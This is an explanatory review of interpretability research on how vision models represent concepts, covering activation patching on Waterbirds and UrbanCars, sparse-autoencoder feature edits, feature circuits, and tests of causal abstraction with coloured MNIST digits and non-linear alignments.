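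The studies disagree more directly about how local the information is. Tartaglini and colleagues found that it spreads beyond the dots' tokens, while Assouel and colleagues could redirect a model by changing only the keys of the objects' patches. Both findings can be true, because an object's colour may exist in several places while the label that later layers use to find the object stays in its patches. LLaVA-OneVision is the only model in both studies, but the published results for the key edits don't include it.

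## Do these tests work on ordinary photographs?

Researchers have tested high-level models with several variables almost exclusively on images that a program drew or assembled from simple parts. A photograph of a cow in a field may come with the labels "cow" and "grass", but nobody has recorded the light, the pose, the breed or the blur. If we swap a network's internal states between two photographs, we can transfer all these differences along with the one we meant to test.

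Editing software that replaces the grass in the picture with sand may also alter the cow's outline or leave a shadow that no longer fits the scene.

Researchers also have no agreed high-level model for ordinary photographs. In the same-different tasks, the task itself defines the rule for the right answer, but no comparable rule computes "cow" from horns, legs and colour. Without one, we can't predict what the output should be after a swap, so we can't calculate interchange intervention accuracy. Studies of photographs therefore mostly test the smaller claim that one concept affects the output, and some also test where in the network it does so.

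### Removing a background layer by layer

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) run the closest photographic counterpart to the earlier swaps. They study cues, which are visible parts of an image that a classifier uses, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they test whether replacing the network's state in the cue's region still removes the cue's effect on the prediction.

The main datasets for these tests are collages of photographs. In Waterbirds, each image is a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto another of land or water. In the training images, 95 per cent of landbirds appear on land and 95 per cent of waterbirds on water, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object beside the car, and each matches the type of car 95 per cent of the time. Because the images are made of separate layers,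 researchers can change one layer without altering any other pixels.

Each image is paired with a reference image that lacks the cue. When the cue is the background, the reference has the opposite kind of background, so a landbird on land is paired with the same landbird, in the same position, on water. When the cue is the second object in UrbanCars, the reference leaves that object out.

Write z(x) for the score that the network gives to its original answer on image x. The researchers keep a pair only if the cue raises this score by at least 0.5:

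z(original) − z(reference) ≥ 0.5

All the results therefore describe images on which the network does use the cue.

The intervention itself is activation patching. With M equal to 1 at the positions the cue covers and 0 elsewhere, the new state at a layer is:

h_new = (1 − M) ∘ h_original + M ∘ h_reference

A position counts as covered if the cue fills at least a quarter of it. The researchers make the replacement separately at each of 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 points in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They never replace the CLS token.

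They then calculate two measures. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies in the cue's region. For a position u, let d(u) be the length of the vector h_original(u) − h_reference(u):

locality = Σ d(u) over the cue's region ÷ Σ d(u) over all positions, including the CLS token

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes:

withdrawability = [z(original) − z(after replacement)] ÷ [z(original) − z(reference)]

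Withdrawability has the same form as the restoration score in the strawberry experiment. Suppose "landbird" scores 6 on land and 2 on water. If replacing the background's states at an early layer lowers the score from 6 to 2.5, withdrawability is 3.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.88. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers it only to 5.5, withdrawability is about 0.13.

Wang and Lu call a cue locked in when withdrawability is 0.2 or less at three consecutive points, and they call the first of these points the onset. In the table, a depth of 0 is the first point tested and 1 is the last. The brackets give the range of the middle half of the cases.

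| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8 per cent | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1 per cent | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.65) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2 per cent | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.75) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4 per cent | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) |

Local replacement therefore typically stops working after 10 or 11 of the 16 blocks in ResNet-50 and after about 7 of the 12 in the transformer. The two architectures differ less than we might expect given the transformer's global attention. On average, 6.8 per cent of pairs never reached the threshold, and another 3.3 per cent crossed it only briefly.

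Locality usually fell first. In 80 to 89 per cent of the pairs where both measures showed a lasting decline, locality dropped to half its starting value before lock-in. So for a few layers, the background had already affected the network's state outside its own region, but replacing that region still removed most of the background's effect on the answer.

### Why local replacement stops working

Wang and Lu stress that the cue's influence can still be reversed after lock-in. As with the banana pictures, replacing the entire state at any layer would still reproduce the other image's output. Low withdrawability means only that the influence now lies mostly in places the replacement didn't change, which here are the bird's own positions and, in the transformer, the CLS token. The counting network showed the same pattern when moving a rectangle's tokens stopped changing the count.

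In the transformer, withdrawability must be 0 after the last block, because the classifier uses only the CLS token. The informative finding is that control is lost much earlier, at around the seventh block.

ResNet-50 has no CLS token and its classifier averages all positions, so withdrawability after the last block is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the replaced positions. A value below 0.2 there would mean that the bird's positions carry over 80 per cent of the background's effect, even when the background fills most of the picture. That would be striking, but the definition of lock-in doesn't require withdrawability to stay low until the last block.

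The locality threshold is much harder to reach for a large cue, such as a background, than for a small object beside a car. If a background covers 80 per cent of the positions and the difference between the runs is spread evenly, locality is still about 0.8. It can fall to half its starting value only if the difference becomes concentrated on the bird or the CLS token.

Several controls support the main pattern. Exchanging one land background for another didn't produce the same decline, and neither did replacing random regions of equal size. The second control can't be used when the cue covers more than half the image, because the rest of the image is too small. Replacing a wider region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. Drawing the new background at random, instead of from the opposite kind, moved the onset by a median of 0.11 of the network's depth. The two versions ranked the images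 similarly, with a correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 pairs.

Wang and Lu also trained a module to fill in what the cue's region would contain without the cue, so the method needs no reference image at test time. A second small network chooses the layer. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 75.8 to 93.8 per cent, averaged over the two architectures. On UrbanCars, the corresponding figure rose from 47.7 to 77.3 per cent. The method still needs a mask showing where the cue is.

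This module worked best at a layer before lock-in in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, which Wang and Lu treat as independent evidence that the lock-in point matters. But more than half of the layers come before the typical onset, so a layer picked at random would come before lock-in in roughly 53 to 62 per cent of cases. Wang and Lu also trained the module on each image only at a layer before that image's lock-in, so it may do worse at later layers partly because it had less training there.

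The study tests the effect of one concept at a time, not a full causal model. A fuller model would have separate variables for bird type and background type, and a rule for how the network combines them. Waterbirds has images of all four combinations, so researchers could test such a model by swapping the bird region in some image pairs and the background region in others.

Even the single-concept test gets harder without ready-made layers. Wang and Lu also used Spawrious, a set of realistic generated images of four dog breeds in six environments. They needed two segmentation models to outline each dog, and they accepted the result only if the two outlines largely matched. A third model then removed the dog from another picture to supply an empty background, and a detector checked that no animal remained. For ImageNet-9, a dataset that groups everyday objects into nine classes, they could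 use existing versions of each picture with the same object on different backgrounds, which ordinary photo collections lack.

### Letting the network supply the concepts

If nobody has a list of what a photograph contains, one option is to extract a list from the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of recurring activation patterns. It describes each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from the dictionary, which researchers call features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained dictionaries of 24,576 features for vision transformers whose tokens have 768 numbers. For a patch token x, the autoencoder computes:

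f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list f records how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂, with a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. No one specifies the concepts in advance. After training, a person looks at the image patches that activate a feature most strongly and names it. In CLIP, one feature responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes.

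To test a feature, the researchers change its value in f, reconstruct the token and add back whatever the first reconstruction had missed. Everything else cancels out, which leaves:

x_new = x + W_dec (f_new − f)

Researchers therefore edit one feature by adding or subtracting one fixed direction, as in the experiment that changed the output "same" for a pair of shapes. They choose the new value instead of taking it from another image.

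Stevens and colleagues tested a photograph that a classifier using CLIP's features labelled "blue jay". They selected a patch on the bird's wing and found a feature that seemed to stand for blue feathers. When they reduced that feature, the label shifted towards Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another example, they selected the sandy patches of a scene and suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, this time in every patch of the image. The component that labels each patch then changed its labels for the sandy patches to "earth, ground" or "water", and its other labels hardly changed.

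We would expect both results if the features' names are right. But Stevens and colleagues present them as examples and give no success rate over many images. They found the features by hand, so the examples may be unusually clear. The labels in the rest of the sandy scene stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that the feature is independent of other concepts. If suppressing a feature means setting it to zero, the edit does nothing to patches where the feature was already zero.

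Editing a feature in a single patch can also mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that attention mixes information across the image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be what activates it. They traced features in CLIP back to the patches that activated them. One feature that looked like a detector for open mouths also required eyes and a nose, and they describe it as a "roaring face" feature. Someone who named it from the patch where it was most active would choose the wrong concept, and an edit that changed the output would then seem to confirm the mistake.

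The dictionary may also lack the concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, notes that this is a particular problem for removing a bias, because nobody can suppress a feature that the autoencoder never learned. Like the background swaps, these edits test one concept's effect on the output. They don't show how the network combines blue feathers with beak shape.

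### Linking features into a graph

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closer to a causal model with several steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled images. They named about 6,600 of the features by hand. Sixteen volunteers from outside the field judged the features easier to interpret than single neurons.

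The researchers connect features in neighbouring layers into a graph. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, they estimate the importance of the connection as:

I(u → d) = (slope of the class score with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u − u_median)

Here u_median is the feature's median value over the dataset. The formula uses slopes to estimate the effect of resetting u, which is much faster than making every replacement. The method starts with the last-layer features that matter most for the class, then works backwards, keeping the most important features in each layer. The resulting subgraph is called a circuit.

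For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit had features for green in layers 0 to 5, for round shapes from layer 6 and for round fruits by layer 8. From layer 9, one feature responded only to Granny Smiths. This resembles a high-level model in which colour and shape combine to identify the kind of apple.

The researchers checked the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They measured how much of the class score, above a baseline with no circuit, remained when only the circuit's features kept their values. They averaged this over circuits of different sizes and capped it at 100 per cent. They also removed features in one layer and measured how much the values of the circuit's later features fell.

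| Measure | Circuit | Labelled-image ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class score kept | random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| class score kept | selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| class score kept | selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| fall in later features | random features | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
| fall in later features | selected features | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |

All figures are percentages. The selected features preserve most of the class score, so they include most of what matters for it. The evidence for the arrows between them is weaker, since even removing random earlier features reduced later ones by about a third.

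A circuit also lacks the rules a causal model needs. It shows that "round" feeds into "Granny Smith", but it doesn't specify what should happen if an apple's "round" feature took its value from a photograph of a banana. The tests remove features rather than swap their values between photographs, so they can't measure whether the named graph is a causal abstraction of the network. The method also averages each feature over all tokens, which discards its position, and doesn't explain what the attention layers do.

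The most practical test concerned shortcuts, such as the graffiti that often appears in ImageNet photographs of freight cars. Kim and colleagues built a circuit from one photograph for each of seven classes with known shortcuts. In the freight car's circuit, the final feature depended on graffiti, a container and a wheel. A person identified the shortcut feature, and the researchers removed it from the network's state.

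They measured success on photographs that show only the shortcut, such as graffiti with no freight car. A good classifier should give these a lower "freight car" score than real freight cars. Averaged over the classes, the chance that a random real example scored higher than a random shortcut-only photograph rose from 85.4 to 90.4 per cent, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 91.7 per cent, so a feature found in one photograph gave about four fifths of that method's improvement.

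This is good evidence that the graffiti feature affects the class score on real photographs, not only in the picture where the researchers found it. It supports one arrow in the freight car circuit. Removing the wheel or container feature in the same way would help show whether they have the roles their names suggest.

### Editing objects, attributes and relations

The photographs in the GQA dataset come with lists of objects, attributes and relations, which makes up for some of the missing information. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) uses GQA to study two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with 7 billion parameters.

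For each question about a photograph, GPT-4o wrote a variant with one thing changed, such as "red" to "green". A segmentation model found the relevant region, and an image editor changed only that region. The researchers checked the edited photographs and discarded about 10 per cent because the edit had failed or changed something else. They then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly for the original photograph and wrongly for the edited one.

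In the patching step, the researchers ran the model on the edited photograph and restored the original states of the tokens affected by the edit, one layer at a time. They did this separately for the outputs of attention and of the MLPs, and measured:

effect = score of the original answer after patching − its score before patching

Patching had the largest effect at roughly layers 5 to 10 for objects and layers 9 to 15 for attributes and relations. This is consistent with the models identifying objects before their properties, but the ranges overlap.

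Wang and colleagues also replaced each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They called a head positive if this made right answers less likely, and negative if it made right answers more likely on questions the model had got wrong. Positive heads tended to be specific to objects, attributes or relations, while the same negative heads often appeared for all three. Strengthening the positive heads and weakening the negative ones improved accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks, which suggests that the heads matter beyond the edited photographs.

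The patching score tracks only the original answer, so it registers an effect when patching raises the scores of both "red" and "green", even though the model is no closer to changing its answer. The mediation score for position labels avoids this problem. The selection of questions also favours edits with large effects.

V-SEAM compares three kinds of concept but tests the effect of each one separately. It has no high-level model of how, for example, a network finds "the cup on the table" and then identifies its colour. Relations are especially hard to isolate in a photograph, because changing "on the table" to "under the table" means moving the cup, which also changes what surrounds it.

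### Should researchers edit the image or the network?

Some researchers would avoid internal edits altogether. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) proposes changing a property of the image step by step with a text-guided editor and recording how the classifier's output responds. For a property X, such as how dark an animal's fur is, the score is the average steepness of the response:

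score = average of |∇_X F(I_X)|

I_X is the image with the property set to X, and F is the classifier's output. If the property has two values, the score reduces to the absolute difference between two outputs, |F(I_0) − F(I_1)|.

The researchers tried this on networks trained to tell cats from dogs. One network saw only dark cats and light dogs in training, another saw the reverse, and a third saw all combinations. The first classified 93.9 per cent of new images correctly when the colours matched its training, but only 45.8 per cent when they were reversed. When the editor gradually darkened light cats, the scores were 0.0025 for the first network, 0.0041 for the second and 0.0010 for the third. The method therefore identified the two networks known to use fur colour.

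The supplement to the same paper gives several reasons for preferring input edits. One neuron often responds to several concepts, so an internal edit can change more than intended. We can check an edited photograph for unintended changes by looking at it, which we can't do with an edited activation vector. And if a network never learned a property, its internal states may contain nothing corresponding to that property for us to edit.

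The last reason is strong when we want to know whether a network uses a property at all. If darkening the fur never changes the output, we have a clear answer for the images tested. A failed search for a "fur colour" direction could mean either that the network ignores fur colour or that the search was poor. Internal edits are also hard to inspect. Turning an edited state back into a picture would help, but *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) notes that connecting a classifier's concepts to an image generator often requires separate training for each type of representation.

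The objection about mixed neurons is serious when a researcher sets a neuron or a feature to a chosen value. Swapping internal values between two well-matched images largely avoids the problem, because the images differ only in the concept under test.

Input edits also need checking, because a failed edit can make an important property look irrelevant. The supplement shows a cat and a dog whose backgrounds the editor failed to change properly at any of the settings tried. More fundamentally, input edits don't locate a concept within the network. They can show that fur colour changes the answer, but not whether the network first represents it as a separate variable, in which layer, or how the network combines fur colour with ear shape.

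To test for causal abstraction, researchers need both kinds of edit. Editing the input defines the concept and shows whether it affects the output, and swapping activations between runs shows where the network represents it. Wang and Lu's study and V-SEAM already combine the two by using an edited image for the second run. To test a full causal model on photographs, researchers would also need a rule that predicts the answer when two concepts change together.

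## How does a wrong causal model show itself when it fits every image seen?

Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they give the same answer for every image in a dataset. They can still describe different computations, but their predictions differ only for images outside the dataset, so telling them apart requires making such images. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which images to make and tests it on coloured handwritten digits.

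### Size or hue?

The task simplifies the pointer puzzle that Geiger and colleagues used with ResNet-18. Each image shows three MNIST digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The answer is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small.

Each digit also has a hue between 0 (green) and 1 (red). In the observed images, large digits have hues from 0.75 to 1 and small digits have hues from 0 to 0.25. A network could therefore classify every digit with a hue of at least 0.5 as large, without using shape. Both this hue rule and the intended shape rule give the right answer for every observed image.

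Suppose the pointer is a red 7, the left digit a green 2 and the right digit a red 9. We can work out what each rule predicts after an edit:

| Edit | Shape rule | Hue rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| recolour the 9 green | 1 | 0 |
| recolour the 7 green | 1 | 0 |
| recolour the 2 red | 1 | 1 |
| replace the 9 with a red 3 | 0 | 1 |

Recolouring the 9 leaves its shape unchanged, so the shape rule still gives 1, but the 9 now counts as small under the hue rule. Recolouring the 7 also separates the rules, because under the hue rule the pointer now selects the green 2. Recolouring the 2 does not separate them, since neither rule selects it.

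Swapping internal states between observed images doesn't distinguish the two rules either, as in the bar example with coins that always agree. Every observed digit is either large and red or small and green, so both rules predict the same output after a swap. If the network uses hue, both rules can reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The ResNet-18 project with three invented classes had the same problem, because background colour always matched the class.

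### More of the same images

Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on up to 60,000 observed images. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers recoloured one digit or replaced it with a digit of the other size, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26 per cent of these edits.

The networks' score is what we would expect if they relied on hue entirely rather than partly, because the two rules disagree on only 26.6 per cent of the edits. About half of the edits give a digit a hue that the hue rule maps to the wrong size, and only about half of those involve a digit that affects the answer.

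The table shows how often the networks disagreed with the shape rule, in per cent, when some training digits had a random hue.

| Digits with a random hue | 1,000 training images | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

More images of the original kind made no difference, but a few images with mismatched hues did.

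A better learning method couldn't solve this problem without further assumptions or different images. Write d for the share of edits on which two rules disagree. Whatever rule a method chooses, it must satisfy:

d(chosen, shape) + d(chosen, hue) ≥ d(shape, hue) = 0.266

At least one of the two terms on the left must therefore be 0.133 or more. The observed images are the same whichever rule is true, so they can't be used to determine which error the method is making. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which holds for any amount of observed data.

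### Choosing edits that separate the candidates

Their method, Interventional Separation Selection, starts with every candidate causal model that fits the observed data. It finds an edit for which at least two candidates predict different outputs, applies it to the network and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong output. It repeats this until no allowed edit separates any of the remaining candidates. An edit is allowed if it departs from the original image by no more than a chosen limit, called the radius.

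We can follow the method by hand in the Boolean version of the task, which is in an appendix to the paper. The ink is either pure red or pure green, and the network classifies each digit as large or small. It could classify each digit in four ways that fit the observed images, so three digits give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates.

Take the red 7, green 2 and red 9 again. Two edits show how the network judges the right digit:

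| The network calls the right digit large if it has | Output with a green 9 | Output with a red 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a large shape | 1 | 0 |
| red ink | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 |
| either | 1 | 1 |

This leaves 16 candidates. Two more edits, recolouring the pointer and replacing it with a small red digit, reduce these to four, because the output shows whether the network has selected the 9 or the 2. The remaining four differ only in how they judge the left digit, which the pointer doesn't select. The last two edits must therefore change the pointer as well as the left digit. If the network judges the pointer by shape, we replace the pointer with a small digit; if by colour, we recolour it green. That makes six edits, and no method could always distinguish 64 candidates with fewer than six yes-or-no answers.

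If the true model was among the original candidates, every candidate left when the method stops correctly predicts the network's output for every allowed edit, including those nobody tried. This is because the true model always predicts the output correctly, so the method never discards it. The remaining candidates all agree on every allowed edit, so they all agree with the true model. Researchers can check that the candidates agree with each other without knowing which one is true.

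The certificate depends on the true model being among the candidates. If every candidate makes a wrong prediction at some point, the method discards them all and the problem is obvious. But wrong candidates can also end up agreeing with one another.

### The main experiment

The main experiment uses continuous hues and networks built specially for the test, which differ from the ordinary convolutional networks above. Each digit has its own small convolutional network, which ends in a single unit with a value Z between −1 and 1. The rest of the computation is:

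Z_selected = Z_right if Z_pointer is above 0, and Z_left otherwise

probability of answer 1 = σ(γ × Z_selected + β)

Here σ turns a number into a probability, and γ and β are learned constants. Khanzadeh and colleagues built one unit for each digit, so they knew the alignment in advance and only had to find out how each unit's value depends on shape and hue. They acknowledge that a network with distributed representations would first need a learned alignment, such as one from DAS.

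Hue is continuous, so there are infinitely many candidates. For each edit, an optimisation program calculates the highest and lowest output that any remaining candidate allows. The method stops when these two outputs differ by at most 0.05 for every allowed edit. Recolouring a digit counts as the change in hue, and replacing it with a digit of the other size counts as 1.

The test covered 15 networks for which the candidates were suitable, with ten images each. Nine had learned the task from images in which hue matched size always, usually or half the time, and was otherwise random. The other six had learned to respond to known mixtures of shape and hue. With a radius of 0.5, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, out of about 212 allowed. The average was 7.6 for networks whose training hues always matched size, and 21.1 for those with the most random hues. Networks that use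 shape respond differently to different handwriting, so the observed images give less information about how they respond to a particular digit.

Choosing networks by their accuracy on observed images would have favoured the wrong ones. Those trained only on matching hues scored 100.0 per cent, while those trained with the most random hues scored 98.7 per cent.

The true model was among the candidates for 96 per cent of the images. In all 1,728 runs on those images, including runs in other settings, the certificate was correct for every allowed intervention. The paper proves that this must happen, so the runs mainly show that the program works as intended. For the other 4 per cent of images, a digit had produced a value outside the range estimated from the observed data, and 12 per cent of the certificates were wrong.

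Each certificate covers only edits of one image within a given radius. Replacing a digit counts as a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.5 allows only modest changes of hue. For the networks trained on matching hues, the shape model was wrong by more than 0.05 on only 6 per cent of these edits, but on 32 per cent of edits within a radius of 1. A researcher who tried only small edits might therefore conclude that the shape model was nearly right. Certifying the larger radius took 37.6 edits per image on average.

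### A unit that the network ignores

Khanzadeh and colleagues also built three networks for which every candidate causal model was wrong. Every candidate assumes that the network uses its pointer unit to select a digit, but these networks ignore that unit and use a separate encoder of the pointer's image. The unit and the encoder both respond to hue and agree on every observed image, so the candidates still fit the recorded data perfectly.

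The certificates were still correct for edits to the image, because the candidates can describe a network that selects a digit by the pointer's hue. The error matters when the allowed interventions include setting the pointer's unit directly to one of five fixed values. Every candidate predicts that changing the unit from positive to negative will make the network select the other digit, but in these networks this change has no effect. With a radius of 1, 97 per cent of runs ended with a void certificate, one that is wrong for at least one allowed intervention.

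The method misses the error because it tests only interventions for which the candidates predict different results. The candidates all assign the same role to the pointer's unit, so the method doesn't test that role, and running the method again wouldn't help.

A separate set of random checks can help. Twenty random interventions refuted 69 per cent of the void certificates, which means that 31 per cent passed. If a share ρ of the allowed interventions contradicts a certificate, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

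chance of refutation = 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

If ρ were the same for every void certificate, a 69 per cent success rate with twenty checks would imply a ρ of about 6 per cent. By our calculation, refuting 95 per cent of void certificates would then take about 50 checks. But ρ varies, and certificates that fail on very few interventions would need many more checks.

Choosing interventions at random from the start also works well against a wrong set of candidates, eliminating every candidate in 97 per cent of the runs on these networks. When the candidates were suitable, however, random image edits with a radius of 0.5 had an average total cost of 33.9 per image, compared with 4.0 for the method's own choices. It therefore makes sense to choose edits that separate the candidates first, then run random checks on those that remain.

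### How a failed intervention can mislead

The Boolean version, whose results are separate from those of the main experiment, covers 50 networks with 50 images each. In this version, ordinary convolutional networks disagree with the shape rule on 50 per cent of single edits, because every edit makes a digit's colour and size conflict. When the method could change up to two things in the image, it never needed more than six edits. Under the same limit, every certificate that covered internal changes was void for the ten networks that ignore the pointer's unit, and twenty random checks refuted 93 per cent of these certificates.

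In these ten networks, the ignored unit responds to the pointer's shape, while the output depends on the pointer's colour. The unit gives the right size for 99 per cent of digits whose colour and size conflict. A probe on this unit would therefore support the shape model, although the rest of the network doesn't use the unit.

One run shows how the method can misinterpret a failed intervention. The image had a 7 as the pointer and a 9 on the right. To test the left digit, the method flipped the pointer's unit, which should have made the network select the left digit, and then edited that digit. The flip had no effect, and the network kept outputting 1 because of the 9. The method attributed these outputs to the left digit and inferred that the network classifies it as large if it has a large shape or red ink, when the error was in the assumption about the pointer.

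### Reading a pattern of failures

A single failed intervention can have many explanations, so we need to look at which interventions fail together. The table gives our suggestions for four common explanations. We assume that the network answers the unedited images correctly, because otherwise a failure may have nothing to do with the proposed model.

| Explanation | Typical pattern | Useful next test |
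|---|---|---|
| wrong variable | swaps fail when two correlated properties conflict | predict the same swaps with the other property |
| missing route | swaps have only part of the predicted effect | edit the image while holding the aligned state fixed |
| wrong location | swaps do nothing, although editing the image works | try the same swap at other layers and positions |
| model holds for some inputs | swaps succeed within groups of images but fail between them | predict the group of new images |

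A causal model with the wrong variable makes regular errors. Suppose we take the state for a green 9 from a source image and insert it as the selected digit. If the network uses hue, it will respond every time as if the digit were small. A causal model based on hue would predict all these outputs correctly, so we can compare the two models on the same swaps without running the network again.

A missing route means the aligned state affects the output, but the same concept also reaches the output by a path the high-level model leaves out. For example, a network might average the value of the pointer's unit with that of a second encoder before choosing a digit. Replacing the unit's value would then change the answer only when the second encoder's value was weak. If we recolour the pointer but hold its unit fixed, any change in the answer must come through the other path.

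The problem with the networks that don't use the pointer's unit is closer to a wrong location. Their output still depends on the pointer's hue, and the high-level model could be correct if we aligned the pointer variable with the second encoder. But a swap can also have no effect because the network has another copy of the information, as in the counting experiments, or because the pointer doesn't select the digit. So we have to choose base images for which the high-level model predicts a change, then try swapping several places at once.

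### When a model holds for only some inputs

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* tests the idea that a network may need different high-level models for different inputs. Its example, in which GPT-2 adds three numbers, shows why this might be necessary. Up to layer 4, the network keeps the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total remains. In the layers between, high-level models that use a partial sum are right for some swaps and wrong for others. A score of 70 per cent in such a layer could mean that a model is right for most inputs or misleading in general.

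A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several simpler models. If a network judged clearly written digits by shape and unclear ones by hue, for instance, a combined model could be:

judged size = size according to shape, if the digit is clearly written

judged size = size according to hue, otherwise

This example is hypothetical, because the paper tests only language models. To find the groups in practice, the method tests every pair of inputs twice, so that each input serves once as the base and once as the source. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. For each simple model, an algorithm starts with the inputs that pair best with the others and adds more until the average score would fall below a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group and repeats the search on the remaining inputs.

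Any inputs that are left over go to a trivial model, which gives the right answer without any intermediate steps. This model always has a perfect score because it makes no claim about how the network reaches its answer. The paper therefore reports a second number, called strength:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model ÷ all inputs)

In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single model covered more than half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed. One combined model covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When the required score was 80 per cent, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them gave no advantage. In the largest-set measure that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021, a single failed swap kept two inputs out of the same set.

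The algorithm chooses inputs because their swaps succeed, so a high score within a group is partly guaranteed. To show that the groups mean something, we need a description of them that also works for new inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds this step by training a classifier to predict an input's group.

One experiment tested GPT-2 on a task whose answer is true if A and B are both true, or if C is true. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, but with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 0.78. When the researchers grouped together inputs that could be swapped successfully with each other, "A and B" was mostly false in one group and mostly true in the other. Classifiers could also predict which group a new input belonged to.

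We would expect this pattern if the place held only C. Moving C gives the right result within either group, but it fails between groups whenever the source's C is false, because the base's own value of "A and B" then determines the answer. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, we calculate an IIA of 81 per cent, close to the reported score. When the researchers added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at another position. In this case, the two groups reflected one missing variable rather than two different procedures.

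The same kind of sorting could reveal a wrong variable in the coloured-digit task. If the network uses hue, the shape model succeeds on all swaps between images in which hue matches size. These images would form one large group, and the failures would involve images in which hue and size conflict. A classifier could identify that difference, but only if the test included images with this conflict.

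## Can a high score be misleading?

Even an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent doesn't prove that a network uses the proposed concepts when it processes ordinary images. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the network's activations that produce the predicted answers. If the search is flexible enough, it may produce those answers itself or through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

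### An alignment that does the computing

DAS rotates a layer's activations before a swap, but the definition of causal abstraction would also allow a more complicated function, as long as we can undo it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on this function, a network matches any high-level model of its task if five assumptions hold:

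- We can list all possible inputs, even if the list never ends.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different states.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the high-level model, with a coordinate for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, some alignment always exists for which every swap of states taken from real inputs gives the predicted answer.

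To see why, suppose we number all the images, and the base is image 17 and the source is image 42. The function recodes each network state so that every coordinate contains the number of the image. When we swap the coordinate for one variable, that coordinate of the base changes to 42 and the others still contain 17. No image produces this mixture, so we can choose which network state the function turns it back into. We can work out the high-level model's answer from the two numbers. If that answer is "true", we choose a state from which the network outputs "true". The alignment has then combined the two images, and the later layers only pass on the result.

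The proof shows that such an alignment exists, but not that gradient descent can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear alignments of increasing complexity. They first used the task on which Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS, comparing two pairs of random vectors. With linear alignments, the IIA for the "do these two match" variables again fell sharply in the third layer, but with non-linear alignments it was close to perfect in every layer and so no longer indicated where the network keeps these variables. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex alignment reached an IIA above 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

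The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A non-linear alignment reached 100 per cent for every model size when the weights were random. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training.

These scores came from sentences that the search had not used, so ordinary testing on new examples didn't expose the problem. A harder test exposed it, because the IIA was low on sentences whose names were all missing from the training sentences. No alignment could fit one high-level model, which copies the first object and then computes the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent, probably because the alignment was still too simple.

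The theorem applies to images in principle. A picture of a given size has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values, so the first assumption holds. The second is less certain for convolutional networks, because ReLU and pooling can give two different pictures the same state. The experiments used vectors and sentences, so we don't know how easily one could train a non-linear alignment to fit an untrained image network.

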